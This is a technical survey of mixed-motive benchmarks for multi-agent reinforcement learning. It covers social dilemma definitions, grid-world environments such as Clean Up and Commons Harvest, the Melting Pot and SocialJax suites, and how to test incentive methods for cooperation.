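# Mixed-motive benchmarks for multi-agent reinforcement learning and how to test methods that encourage cooperation

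## What a mixed-motive benchmark is and what it can test

A mixed-motive benchmark consists of a simulated world, in which several learning agents have partly shared and partly conflicting interests, and a procedure for scoring their behavior. Researchers use such benchmarks to study cooperation among agents that each pursue their own reward. The situations come from ordinary life, such as farmers sharing an irrigation canal who all want it maintained but would each rather someone else did the digging. Another example is a fishing ground where every crew wants there to be fish next year but would also like a bigger catch today. In the simulated versions, the agents are usually neural networks that learn by trial and error, so an experimenter can change the rules, retrain the agents and see whether they behave better.

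### Reinforcement learning with several agents

In its basic form, reinforcement learning has a single agent in a world that is in some state at each time step, such as the position of every object on a map. The agent chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent also receives a number, its reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns its observations into actions. An episode is one complete run of the world, and the agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase its return. Most algorithms also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with a low $\gamma$ gives little weight to distant rewards.

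With several agents, a Markov decision process becomes a Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the two differ only in that a joint action, with one component from each agent, replaces the single action, and a list of rewards, one per agent, replaces the single reward. A Markov game therefore consists of a set of $N$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the joint action, and a reward function $r_i$ for each agent $i$. Mixed-motive environments usually add an observation function, which limits what each agent sees. For example, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave each of their five agents a 15-by-15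 view centred on itself.

Those two substitutions cause most of the trouble. Agent $i$ tries to maximise

$$V_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the joint action, and this quantity depends on everybody's policy $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$. A policy that earns a lot beside one set of partners may earn nothing beside another. The partners are also learning, so each agent faces a world that keeps changing under it.

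Games can be classified by how far the agents' reward functions agree. In a fully cooperative setting, all agents receive the same reward, as in Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share the payoff for each soup they serve. In a fully competitive setting, the rewards sum to zero, as in two-player poker. Mixed-motive settings lie between these two. An example is Clean Up, where agents eat apples that grow only while somebody cleans the river. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) notes that a setting is fully cooperative only if the agents' goals are identical, not just symmetric. Two agents who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetric goals but are in conflict. Even teammates who want to win the match may each want to score the winning point.

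In a fully cooperative game, a team has one number to maximise, and in a two-player zero-sum game, a player can aim for the best return it can guarantee against any opponent. Mixed-motive games have no such obvious measure of success. When agents meet repeatedly and are patient enough, nearly every outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its policy on its own. Garrido-Merchán therefore concludes that reporting that an algorithm "converged to an equilibrium" is almost uninformative. The game does not determine which outcomes count as good, so the benchmark's designer has to make that judgement on grounds of welfare or fairness.

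### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to the sequential social dilemma

The standard small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below, listed with the row player's first, come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017).

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
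|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

Researchers label the four payoffs $R$ (the reward for mutual cooperation, here 3), $P$ (the punishment for mutual defection, 1), $S$ (the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector, 0) and $T$ (the temptation to defect on a cooperator, 4). A two-player game is a social dilemma when $R>P$, $R>S$, $2R>T+S$ and at least one of two further inequalities holds. The condition $2R>T+S$ rules out games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

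The further inequalities are greed, $T>R$, and fear, $P>S$. Greed means that an agent gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Fear means that an agent does better by defecting if its partner defects, so cooperating risks exploitation. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Chicken has only greed. In the version Leibo and colleagues use, defecting on a cooperator raises the payoff from 3 to 4, but defecting on a defector lowers it from 1 to 0. Stag Hunt has only fear. Defecting on a cooperator lowers the payoff from 4 to 3, but defecting on a defector raises it from 0 to 1. A credible assurance that the partner will cooperate therefore solves a Stag Hunt but not a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting on a cooperator yields the highest payoff.

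A payoff matrix treats cooperation as a single action. Overfishing is a course of behaviour that an agent has to learn, that comes in degrees, and that others can notice and respond to while it is still going on. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to policies. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. The experimenters took policies that had learned when apples were plentiful and seldom fired, and policies that had learned when apples were scarce and fired often. They paired these policies and filled a two-by-two table with the resulting returns. The table was a Prisoner's Dilemma, as was the one for their second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves hunt prey. Yet the same experimental change could make cooperation more likely in one game and less likely in the other, which the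 two matrices gave no reason to expect.

Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to any number of players, and most later work uses their version. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperation and one that counts as defection. Suppose $\ell$ of the $N$ agents cooperate and the rest defect. Write $R_c(\ell)$ for the average return of the cooperators and $R_d(\ell)$ for that of the defectors. The conditions are:

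1. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: $R_c(N)>R_d(0)$.
2. Mutual cooperation beats being exploited: $R_c(N)>R_c(1)$.
3. Fear, greed or both hold. Fear means $R_d(\ell)>R_c(\ell+1)$ when few others cooperate (small $\ell$). Greed means the same inequality when many others do (large $\ell$).

This version differs from the printed one in two places. Hughes and colleagues write $R_c(0)$ in the second condition, but that return doesn't exist when nobody cooperates, so the sensible reading is the return of a lone cooperator. In the third, they compare $R_d(i)$ with $R_c(i)$, but an agent whose partners include $\ell$ cooperators chooses between $R_c(\ell+1)$ and $R_d(\ell)$. The same paper plots these two curves in its Schelling diagrams, which graph both payoffs against the number of others who cooperate.

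*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-player game that illustrates these conditions. The payoffs are the same as if each player had one unit and could put it in a common pot, where it would grow to 1.5 units that all three share equally.

| Others who cooperate | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

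Full cooperation gives each player a reward of 1.5, more than mutual defection (1) or cooperating alone (0.5). Defecting gives 0.5 more than cooperating in every row of the table, so players have two motives to defect: fear when the others defect and greed when the others cooperate. Longer games need not have both motives. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) reports fear as the motive to defect in a sequential Stag Hunt and greed in Clean Up.

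Under this definition, whether an environment is a dilemma depends on which policies the experimenter labels cooperative, often by setting a cutoff on a behaviour that varies continuously. The averages also hide differences between agents. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) addresses this in the two-player case by writing the inequalities separately for each agent, so that both must prefer mutual cooperation.

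*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses another definition of a social dilemma. Every switch to cooperation must raise the group's total return, every agent must benefit from defecting in at least one situation, and every agent must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The two definitions can classify the same game differently. If a dam holds only when everyone helps build it, a lone builder wastes the effort and lowers the total return. The game therefore fails the first condition, though it can still be a fear-type dilemma under the older definition.

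### Public goods and common-pool resources

Social dilemmas with many players come in two broad kinds. In a public goods dilemma, some players must give something up to provide a benefit that everyone shares, such as the clean river in Clean Up, and the danger is that too few will contribute. In a common-pool resource dilemma, the resource already exists, but each user's consumption leaves less for the rest. The danger is overuse, so cooperating means holding back. In Commons Harvest, for instance, apples stop growing back in a patch that the agents have picked bare.

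A method can succeed on one kind of game and fail on the other, so testing it on only one can mislead. Hughes and colleagues modified their agents' rewards with two penalties, one for earning more than others (a crude model of guilt) and one for earning less (envy). The guilt penalty raised cooperation in the public-good game, but the envy penalty did not. In the common-pool game, guilt helped only a little and envy helped much more, even when just one agent in five had it, because envious agents used a punishment beam to fine those who overharvested.

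### Three things a benchmark can test

A benchmark can test an agent's social skill, a learning algorithm, or an incentive method, and researchers do not always distinguish between these three uses. An incentive method is any change to rewards, rules or institutions that is meant to make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested agents.

A test of social skill places a trained agent among other agents and measures how well it performs. *M3-BENCH* (2026) tests agents based on large language models, using 24 tasks across four levels of social complexity. It examines what the agents do, the reasons they give and what they say to one another.

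To test learning algorithms, researchers train agents with each one in the same environments and compare the results. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine fast environments for this. Its baselines also show how easily such a comparison can confuse the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the reward. They include one algorithm twice, once with individual rewards and once with a common reward, where every agent receives the group's total. The common reward removes the conflict of interest without changing the learning rule. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) guards against this confusion by keeping the game's payoffs separate from the reward used in training, and it tests 16 algorithms under three reward settings.

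An agent's discount factor $\gamma$ and memory can also mislead an experimenter about the algorithm being tested. Garrido-Merchán analyzes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation payoff of 5, in which each player cooperates until the other defects once and then defects for good. Permanent cooperation is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$ and immediate defection $5+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so cooperation holds up only when $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. If an experimenter finds defection at $\gamma=0.4$ and cooperation at $\gamma=0.6$, the difference follows from this threshold and shows nothing about the algorithm. An agent without memory cannot follow this strategy at any $\gamma$.

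A test of an incentive method keeps the agents and games the same and varies the incentives. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports such a comparison with six language models. On a scale where 0 is the outcome if everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome, the models averaged 0.072 with no mechanism and 0.801 when they could sign contracts that moved payoffs between them. Such a result means little unless the agents stay selfish. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, excludes work in which agents share rewards or success requires controlling how every agent is built.

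Melting Pot, the best-known suite in the field, ranks learning algorithms by the social skill of the agents they produce, which can make it a poor benchmark for incentives. In the protocol from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), researchers train a focal population (the agents under test) in an environment, then place some of those agents among unfamiliar, pre-trained background agents. No agent learns during the test. This design is sensible for measuring how agents handle strangers, but an incentive works largely by changing what other agents find worth doing. Background agents that have stopped learning cannot adapt to a fine, and those that never had the option of signing a contract will not sign one. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) instead assumes that a planner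 sets incentives for a population whose members adapt to the planner and to each other.

The score can also reward defection. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) uses the average return of the focal agents and leaves out the background players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a single focal agent paired with a background player that always cooperates would score 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, although defection cuts the pair's total from 6 to 4. Agapiou and colleagues chose this score because total return is always zero in their zero-sum games, and they suggest the background players' return as a secondary measure. But a test of an incentive method has to report the effect on everybody as a main result. Tewolde would also count outsiders, because agents can cooperate with one another at a third party's expense.

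Agapiou and colleagues also say that "anything goes" in training except training on the test set. A team may therefore train its agents on a common reward and compare them with agents that were each trained on their own reward. This comparison is fair for measuring how well the trained agents behave, but it can't show whether an incentive works on selfish agents, because agents trained on a common reward aren't selfish.

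These are faults of the testing procedure, and the environments remain useful. Willis and colleagues took three Melting Pot environments, removed the background players, and trained selfish agents together while making them share more and more of their rewards, to find how much sharing it took to make them cooperate. It is harder to compare quite different methods this way. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an agent trained by reinforcement learning is built for one mechanism, and it is unclear what "the same agent" would be under another. An agent that has learned to bargain over contracts has different actions available from one that has learned to hand out fines. The closest substitute for using the same agent is to retrain from scratch under each method, with the same learning algorithm, network and amount of training.

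## Choosing among the existing environments

Training every agent from scratch under each method takes many runs, so the amount of compute an environment needs matters almost as much as its rules. Nearly all the established environments are grid worlds, in which agents move around a map of squares, see only the squares near them and act at the same time. They differ in how an agent can help or hurt the others, how soon the effects appear and how many agents share them.

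### Gathering and Wolfpack

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues introduced two games, each for two players. In Gathering, an apple is worth 1 and grows back a fixed number of steps after a player takes it. Two hits with a player's beam remove the other player for a fixed time. Removing the other player earns no reward, but it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or removal lasted longer.

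In Wolfpack, when either of the two wolves touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Some agents learned to cooperate by meeting up first and then hunting together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner before catching it. Leibo and colleagues found that Wolfpack can be a Stag Hunt, a Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of Chicken, depending on the capture distance and the bonus for hunting together. Pant and Yu's description of it as a Stag Hunt extended over time therefore holds only for some settings.

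Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, which are both outside the two suites that most of this section covers. Defecting in Gathering takes skill because the agent has to aim at a moving rival, whereas picking apples peacefully hardly depends on the other player. In Wolfpack, the joint hunt is the harder behavior to learn. So if an incentive method fails in a game like Wolfpack, the agents may have had enough reason to cooperate but never learned how.

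### Commons Harvest and Clean Up

Commons Harvest is a common-pool resource dilemma and Clean Up a public goods dilemma. Seven agents take part in each.

In Commons Harvest, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. The chance that an eaten apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of it. Agapiou and colleagues give these probabilities, from which we can calculate the average time an apple takes to grow back.

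| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.025 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

Once agents pick a patch bare, it does not regrow for the rest of the episode. A lone agent would have no reason to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of the episode, but with seven agents, each has a reason to take it before another does.

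The game comes with three maps. In the Open version, anyone can reach every patch. The Closed version puts the apples in two rooms with one entrance each, and a single agent with a beam can keep the others out. That agent then faces a much easier problem, because nobody else can take the apples it leaves to regrow. In the Partnership version, defending a room takes two agents, and each has to trust the other not to overharvest.

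The Open map is a better test of restraint than the Closed map. On the Closed map, total return can rise because a few agents have shut out the rest, which a study could mistake for cooperation. Agapiou and colleagues note that the agents could take turns instead, but they have never seen agents learn to do so. Their score is an average over the tested agents, so a more equal outcome would not in itself raise it.

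In Clean Up, apples are again worth 1 each, but they grow in an orchard at a rate that depends on how polluted a nearby river is. Pollution builds up, and above a certain level apples stop growing. Agents can clean the river only at short range, so an agent has to leave the orchard to clean and earns nothing while it does. In the Melting Pot version, agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 50 steps.

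Guo and colleagues state the growth rule as a formula. If $f$ is the fraction of river squares that are polluted, an apple grows back with probability

$$P=\alpha\cdot\min\left(\max\left(\frac{f-\theta_d}{\theta_r-\theta_d},\,0\right),\,1\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the maximum growth rate, $\theta_d$ is the pollution level at which growth stops and $\theta_r$ is the level at which growth reaches its maximum. Suppose growth stops at 40% pollution and peaks when the river is completely clean. With 10% of the river polluted, the rate is then $(0.1-0.4)/(0-0.4)$, or 75% of the maximum. The formula fits the game only if $\theta_d$ is the higher threshold. The paper labels it as the lower one, which would make apples grow faster beside a dirtier river. Agapiou and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that growth is "inversely related to the cleanliness" of the river, so anyone rebuilding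 the game should check that apples grow faster as the river gets cleaner.

Clean Up doesn't need every agent to clean. In Melting Pot, apples grow fastest when two agents clean at the same time. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues found that apples grew only if at least three of the seven agents followed policies trained on a common reward. An efficient group therefore has a few cleaners and several eaters, and the cleaners earn little reward unless the agents take turns. An incentive method can solve the free-rider problem in Clean Up and still leave rewards very unequal.

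### Allelopathic Harvest and Territory

In Allelopathic Harvest, agents also disagree about which public good to provide. Sixteen agents share a map with 348 berry plants, 116 each of red, green and blue. Agents eat ripe berries and can replant unripe ones in another colour. An agent gets a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. By default, eight agents prefer red and eight prefer green.

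At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability $5\times10^{-6}\,b$, where $b$ is the number of plants of that colour on the whole map. Berries therefore ripen faster when one colour dominates. If agents eat the berries as soon as they ripen, the starting mixture yields about 0.2 berries per step across the map, and a map of a single colour yields about 0.6. Over an episode of 2,000 steps, with all agents eating equal shares, the returns per agent would be roughly these:

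| Colours on the map | Agent that prefers red | Agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 34 | 34 |
| All red | 151 | 76 |
| All green | 76 | 151 |

These figures exclude the time that agents spend walking and replanting, but they show why agreement is hard to reach. Both groups gain from agreeing on either colour, but each gains more if the other gives way. Each agent also does better by eating while others do the planting.

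Its sanctions are also unusually detailed. A first hit with the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. A second hit within 50 steps removes the agent for 25 steps and deducts 10 points, the value of five favourite berries. An agent's body takes the colour of whatever it last planted and may turn white when it eats, so others can partly see who has been contributing.

In Territory, agents claim walls as property by painting them, either by touch or by flinging paint up to two squares. The paint dries after 25 steps, and each dry wall then gives its owner a reward at random, about once every 100 steps. Agents can paint over one another's walls or attack with a beam. Two hits destroy a wall permanently or remove an agent for the rest of the episode, which frees all that agent's walls.

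The Open and Rooms versions have nine agents, and Inside Out has five. In Rooms, each agent starts in its own room, so a peaceful division is obvious and easy to carry out. An agent that invades a neighbour may gain a lot, but it leaves its own walls undefended, which gives a third agent a reason to invade. The fighting can destroy walls that would have given an agent reward for the whole episode.

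Territory may not pass the formal test for a social dilemma. Guo and colleagues list a version of it in the notes to their code but warn that it might not be a social dilemma, and they left it out of the nine environments in their paper. Territory is better suited to studying conflict over boundaries than to a test that needs a clear cooperative policy and a clear selfish one.

### Coins, Coop Mining, Gift Refinements and the matrix games

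The remaining games depend on interactions between a few agents at a time. The simplest is Coins, which has two players, each assigned a colour. Coins appear at random, with either colour equally likely. A player gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by leaving coins of the other player's colour.

Coins has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Picking up the partner's coin earns the picker 1 but lowers the pair's total by 1. If both players take coins of either colour, half the coins add 1 to the pair's total and half subtract 1, so the total averages zero. If both take only their own colour, every coin adds 1. The harm is immediate and it is obvious which player caused it, so Coins is a good first check that a method works at all. Success in Coins is weak evidence that a method will work in dilemmas where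 the damage is slow or spread over many agents.

Coop Mining has six agents and two kinds of ore. An agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1. Gold gives each miner a reward of 8, but in Melting Pot exactly two agents have to mine it within three steps of each other. If no other agent helps, or too many do, the ore reverts to its original state and nobody gets a reward. Agapiou and colleagues compare the game to a Stag Hunt, since an agent that tries for gold risks wasting time it could have used to mine iron.

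Guo and colleagues also class it as a Stag Hunt, but they changed the rule so that two to four agents can share a piece of gold. When they measured the payoffs, the main motive to defect was greed, which a pure Stag Hunt lacks. Agents that cooperated tended to ignore the iron, so a defector could take all of it. A small rule change, or the habits that agents learn, can give a game a different dilemma from the one its designers intended.

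Gift Refinements is based on the Trust Game from behavioural economics, in which one player sends money to another, the amount triples on the way, and the receiver decides how much to return. In the grid version, agents find raw tokens and can consume them for 1 each or give them away. A raw token given to another agent becomes three refined tokens, each of which can triple once more. Refined tokens are worth no more than raw ones, so the gain comes only from having more of them.

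If one agent gives away its only token, the receiver gets three. If the receiver sends one of those back, it also becomes three, leaving the first agent with three tokens and the second with two. Without the gift, the first would have had one and the second none. The pair would have nine tokens to share if they refined everything fully, but the receiver can also keep all three from the first gift. Guo and colleagues also group this game with the Stag Hunts, which makes sense for agents that already give and return tokens regularly. A single gift, however, is like cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the giver loses a token whatever the receiver does next. Melting Pot's version has six agents and SocialJax's has five.

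Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix puts the payoff table itself into a grid world. Agents collect green "cooperate" tokens and red "defect" tokens, starting with one of each. When one agent hits another with its beam, the game compares what they are carrying. An agent's level of cooperation is the share of its tokens that are green. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two agents' shares, written as vectors (cooperate, defect), the first agent receives $v_1^{\mathsf T}Av_2$, where in Melting Pot

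$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For example, an agent with four green tokens and one red is 80% cooperative, and a partner with one green and three red is 25% cooperative. The first agent gets $0.8\times0.75+0.2\times2=1$, and its partner gets $0.25\times2.4+0.75\times4.2=3.75$. Both then leave the map briefly and start again with one token of each kind.

Agents cannot see what others are carrying, but they can watch what others pick up and choose whom to approach. In Melting Pot, the Arena version has eight agents and the Repeated version has two. Chicken, Stag Hunt and several other matrix games use the same setup, so a researcher can change the dilemma while keeping the map and the required skills almost the same, which allows a cleaner comparison than any of the other grid worlds.

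### What Melting Pot 2.0 and SocialJax contain

Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot* package contains over 50 substrates, which are physical worlds with their own rules, and over 256 scenarios, which add unfamiliar agents to those worlds. Someone studying mixed motives has fewer distinct environments to choose from, because some substrates are variants of one game on different maps, some are purely cooperative, such as the cooking games, and a few are zero-sum. Agapiou and colleagues say that a clear majority of the scenarios have mixed incentives.

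Several of Melting Pot's lesser-known substrates have features that the famous ones lack. In Fruit Market, apple farmers and banana farmers can post offers such as two apples for one banana, and a trade happens when two nearby agents make matching offers. In Hidden Agenda, one of five agents is secretly an impostor, and the agents vote on whom to expel. Daycare pairs a parent who can reach every fruit with a child who knows which fruit it can eat.

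SocialJax has nine environments. Three are maps of Commons Harvest, and the others are Coins, Clean Up, Coop Mining, Gift Refinements, Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena and Mushrooms. In Mushrooms, each of five agents can eat a red mushroom worth 1 to itself, a green one worth 2 that all agents share, or a blue one worth 3 that goes entirely to the others. The rewards are immediate, although what agents eat also affects which mushrooms grow back. Comparing Mushrooms with Clean Up can therefore help separate agents that won't make a sacrifice from agents that can't connect a sacrifice with a delayed reward.

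| Environment | Agents in Melting Pot | Agents in SocialJax | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | 2 | Own gain against a larger loss to the partner |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 7 | Overuse of a shared resource |
| Clean Up | 7 | 7 | Free riding on a public good |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | not included | Free riding, and disagreement over which crop to grow |
| Territory | 5 or 9 | not among the nine | Peaceful division or invasion |
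| Coop Mining | 6 | 6 | Safe work alone or risky joint work |
| Gift Refinements | 6 | 5 | Trusting others to return a favour |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | 2 or 8 | 5 | Exploiting a cooperative partner |
| Mushrooms | 5 | 5 | Own food or food for the group |

For Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, Guo and colleagues give five agents in their list of environments but four in their description of the rules, so users should check the number in the configuration. They also lowered the payoff for cooperating with a defector from 0 to −1 and made the mushrooms take longer to digest. Agents in both suites see an 11-by-11 field of squares, but Melting Pot presents it as an 88-by-88-pixel image and SocialJax as a grid of numbers. Returns from the two suites are therefore not comparable, even for games with the same name.

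SocialJax also provides a separate measure of cooperation for each environment, such as the number of river squares that agents clean. These measures also need careful interpretation. In Commons Harvest, the measure is the number of apples left on the map, which is high both when agents harvest wisely and when they hardly harvest at all.

### What a billion steps cost

Agapiou and colleagues trained each of their agents for a billion steps. Guo and colleagues completed that many steps of Coins in SocialJax within three hours on a machine with one Nvidia A100 graphics processor and 14 processor cores. Extrapolating from measured speed, they estimated that Melting Pot's version would take about 150 hours with the training library RLlib and about 1,300 hours with another library, Stable-Baselines3.

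The difference in speed determines which experiments a small group can run. Comparing five incentive methods in three versions of a game, with five random seeds for each, takes 75 runs. On this one machine, they would take a little over nine days in SocialJax, about 15 months in Melting Pot with RLlib, and 11 years with Stable-Baselines3. These times are for Coins, which needs relatively little computation. For Clean Up, the SocialJax paper estimates that its version is 50 to 140 times faster than the original.

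SocialJax gets its speed from JAX, a Python library that lets thousands of copies of a game run side by side on a graphics processor. A single copy runs slower than the original game. With agents acting at random, one copy of the original Coins ran at about 12,000 steps per second, and one copy in SocialJax ran at about 2,000. With 4,096 copies, SocialJax reached 3.4 million steps per second.

These speeds also suggest that Melting Pot's games account for only part of the running time. At 12,000 steps per second, a single copy of the original Coins would run a billion steps in about 23 hours. Most of the 150 or 1,300 hours must therefore go on training, including image processing. A group committed to Melting Pot could save a lot of time with a faster training program, without changing the environments. It would have to write that program itself, because Guo and colleagues report that the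 code for the three algorithms in Melting Pot's published results was never released.

SocialJax's training curves for its basic selfish agents come from its default setup, in which all agents share one neural network, so what one agent learns changes how they all behave. Guo and colleagues also trained agents with separate networks and found almost the same learning curves and training times. Separate networks are the safer choice for testing incentives because they let agents settle into different roles.

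### JaxMARL, OpenSpiel and PettingZoo

*JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) is a general library that is useful, though not central, to this field. It applies the same approach as SocialJax to a wider range of multi-agent games and reports training runs up to 12,500 times faster than earlier approaches. Most of its games are cooperative. Guo and colleagues count only two that bear on social dilemmas, Coins and STORM, a grid-world version of matrix games. FLAIROx, which distributes the code, also lists ready-made learning algorithms, but several of them, such as VDN and QMIX, learn from a team reward and so cannot serve as selfish baselines.

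OpenSpiel is a library of games and game-theoretic algorithms. It includes a Prisoner's Dilemma and is good for checking a method on a game small enough to solve exactly. However, it has few social dilemmas and no standard test for sequential ones.

PettingZoo's main contribution is a common programming interface, which lets the same training code run on many environments. Pant and Yu describe its two forms, one for games where all agents act at once and one for games where they take turns. The library includes Atari games, chess, Go and poker. Melting Pot has a PettingZoo wrapper, and SocialJax's interface follows JaxMARL's, which is partly based on PettingZoo's. A new benchmark will be much easier for others to use if it adopts one of these interfaces.

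### What the suites provide and what they leave out

Melting Pot 2.0, SocialJax and the 2017 games differ in which features of social life an agent can encounter. The games in the general libraries vary too much for a single entry.

| Feature | Gathering and Wolfpack | Melting Pot 2.0 | SocialJax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 2 | 2 to 16, depending on the substrate | 2 to 7 by default; speed tests used 20 in seven of the nine |
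| Unequal roles | None | Yes, in some substrates: different tastes, abilities or goals | No differences in the reward rules; harvesters and guards in Commons Harvest: Closed |
| Communication | No messages | No general message channel; trade offers in Fruit Market and votes in Hidden Agenda | No messages in the published rules |
| Lasting identity | Only one partner, so no need to tell partners apart | Within an episode in some substrates, such as Territory; training reshuffles player numbers between episodes | None in the published rules |
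| Sanctions | A beam in Gathering that removes a rival for a time | Beams that freeze, fine or remove agents, depending on the substrate | A beam in Commons Harvest that sends agents back to a starting point; no fines in the published rules |
| Rules that agents can change | None | None; Hidden Agenda's votes expel agents but leave the rules alone | None |
| Unfamiliar partners | None supplied | Over 256 scenarios with pre-trained agents | None supplied |

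The row on changeable rules shows whether the agents themselves can change the rules. Experimenters can change a lot in all three, such as how fast apples grow back in Gathering or how many agents take part in SocialJax, but no agent can propose a quota, vote for a fine or appoint a guard. The sanctions are also limited. An agent can hit another with a beam, but nothing in the game ensures that the target deserved it, so agents can use the same beam to punish a free rider or to drive a competitor away from the apples.

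The least visible gap is the lack of a lasting identity. In Melting Pot's baseline training, an agent that cheated in one episode came back in the next under a different player number, so agents could not build a reputation across episodes. They can still respond to what they see within an episode, and the coloured bodies in Allelopathic Harvest help them do so.

### Which environment suits which question

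SocialJax is the sensible default for a first test of an incentive method on selfish learners, because such a test needs many retraining runs. A quick run in Coins will show whether the method works at all. After that, the study should include both Clean Up and the Open version of Commons Harvest, because cooperating means contributing in Clean Up and holding back in Commons Harvest. If the method works in Mushrooms but fails in Clean Up, two likely reasons are that the reward is delayed and that cleaning takes the agent away from the orchard.

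A study of whether the type of dilemma matters should use the matrix games in Melting Pot, because their payoffs can be changed while almost everything else stays the same. Gift Refinements suits questions about reciprocity, because agents help voluntarily and can't be sure the help will be returned. For questions about ownership and exclusion, the Closed version of Commons Harvest is easier to interpret than Territory, provided the study reports how returns are distributed among agents as well as their total.

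Anyone interested in unequal positions or bargaining has to use Melting Pot, which takes a lot of compute, or rebuild the game in JAX. Allelopathic Harvest is the richest option, since its agents have to agree on a crop, share the work of planting it and decide whom to punish, but having sixteen agents makes it hard to tell why a run failed. Bach or Stravinsky in the Matrix is a smaller game to start with, in which both sides gain by choosing the same composer but prefer different ones.

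Melting Pot is also the natural choice when agents will have to deal with strangers, because it includes unfamiliar partners and a procedure for testing agents with them. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that this is demanding when motives are mixed, because an agent has to find out which strangers will reciprocate, cooperate with them, and protect itself from the others. A team could train its agents with little compute in SocialJax, but it could not simply move them to Melting Pot for testing, because the observations and several of the rules differ.

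Some questions need a different kind of simulator. Coopetition-Gym has games with known equilibria, the AI Economist models taxation, and RICE-N models climate negotiations. Concordia and GovSim are designed for agents that run on language models. None of the grid worlds has built-in support for learning agents that make contracts, keep reputations or write their own rules, so researchers have to add it. SocialJax's Clean Up is a practical base for such additions because it is fast and has a clear public good. However, each addition gives the agents new options, which may remove the original game's dilemma.

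## Checking that an environment poses a real dilemma

A researcher who adds contracts or fines to Clean Up can check whether the dilemma remains by measuring what agents earn when they cooperate and when they defect. The standard method is to draw a Schelling diagram. A newer measurement, the self-interest level, estimates how strong the conflict is.

### Drawing a Schelling diagram

The payoffs of a matrix game follow directly from its rules. In a grid world, researchers have to estimate them by experiment:

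1. Train some policies that cooperate and others that defect.
2. Fill the $N$ places in the game with every possible mix, from no cooperators to $N$.
3. Run each mix for many episodes, and average the returns of cooperators and defectors separately.
4. For each number $\ell$ of other agents who cooperate, plot the return from cooperating, $R_c(\ell+1)$, and the return from defecting, $R_d(\ell)$.

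A seven-agent game has eight mixes, so 30 episodes of each come to 240 episodes, which is very little compared with the training.

Step 4 compares the returns one agent would get from cooperating and from defecting, so the two returns come from different groups. Comparing cooperators with defectors inside a single group can give the wrong answer. Suppose apples in Clean Up grow only when three agents clean, and two are already cleaning, so nobody earns anything. If a third agent joins them, those who stay in the orchard will earn more than the cleaners, but the third cleaner may still earn more than it would have by not cleaning.

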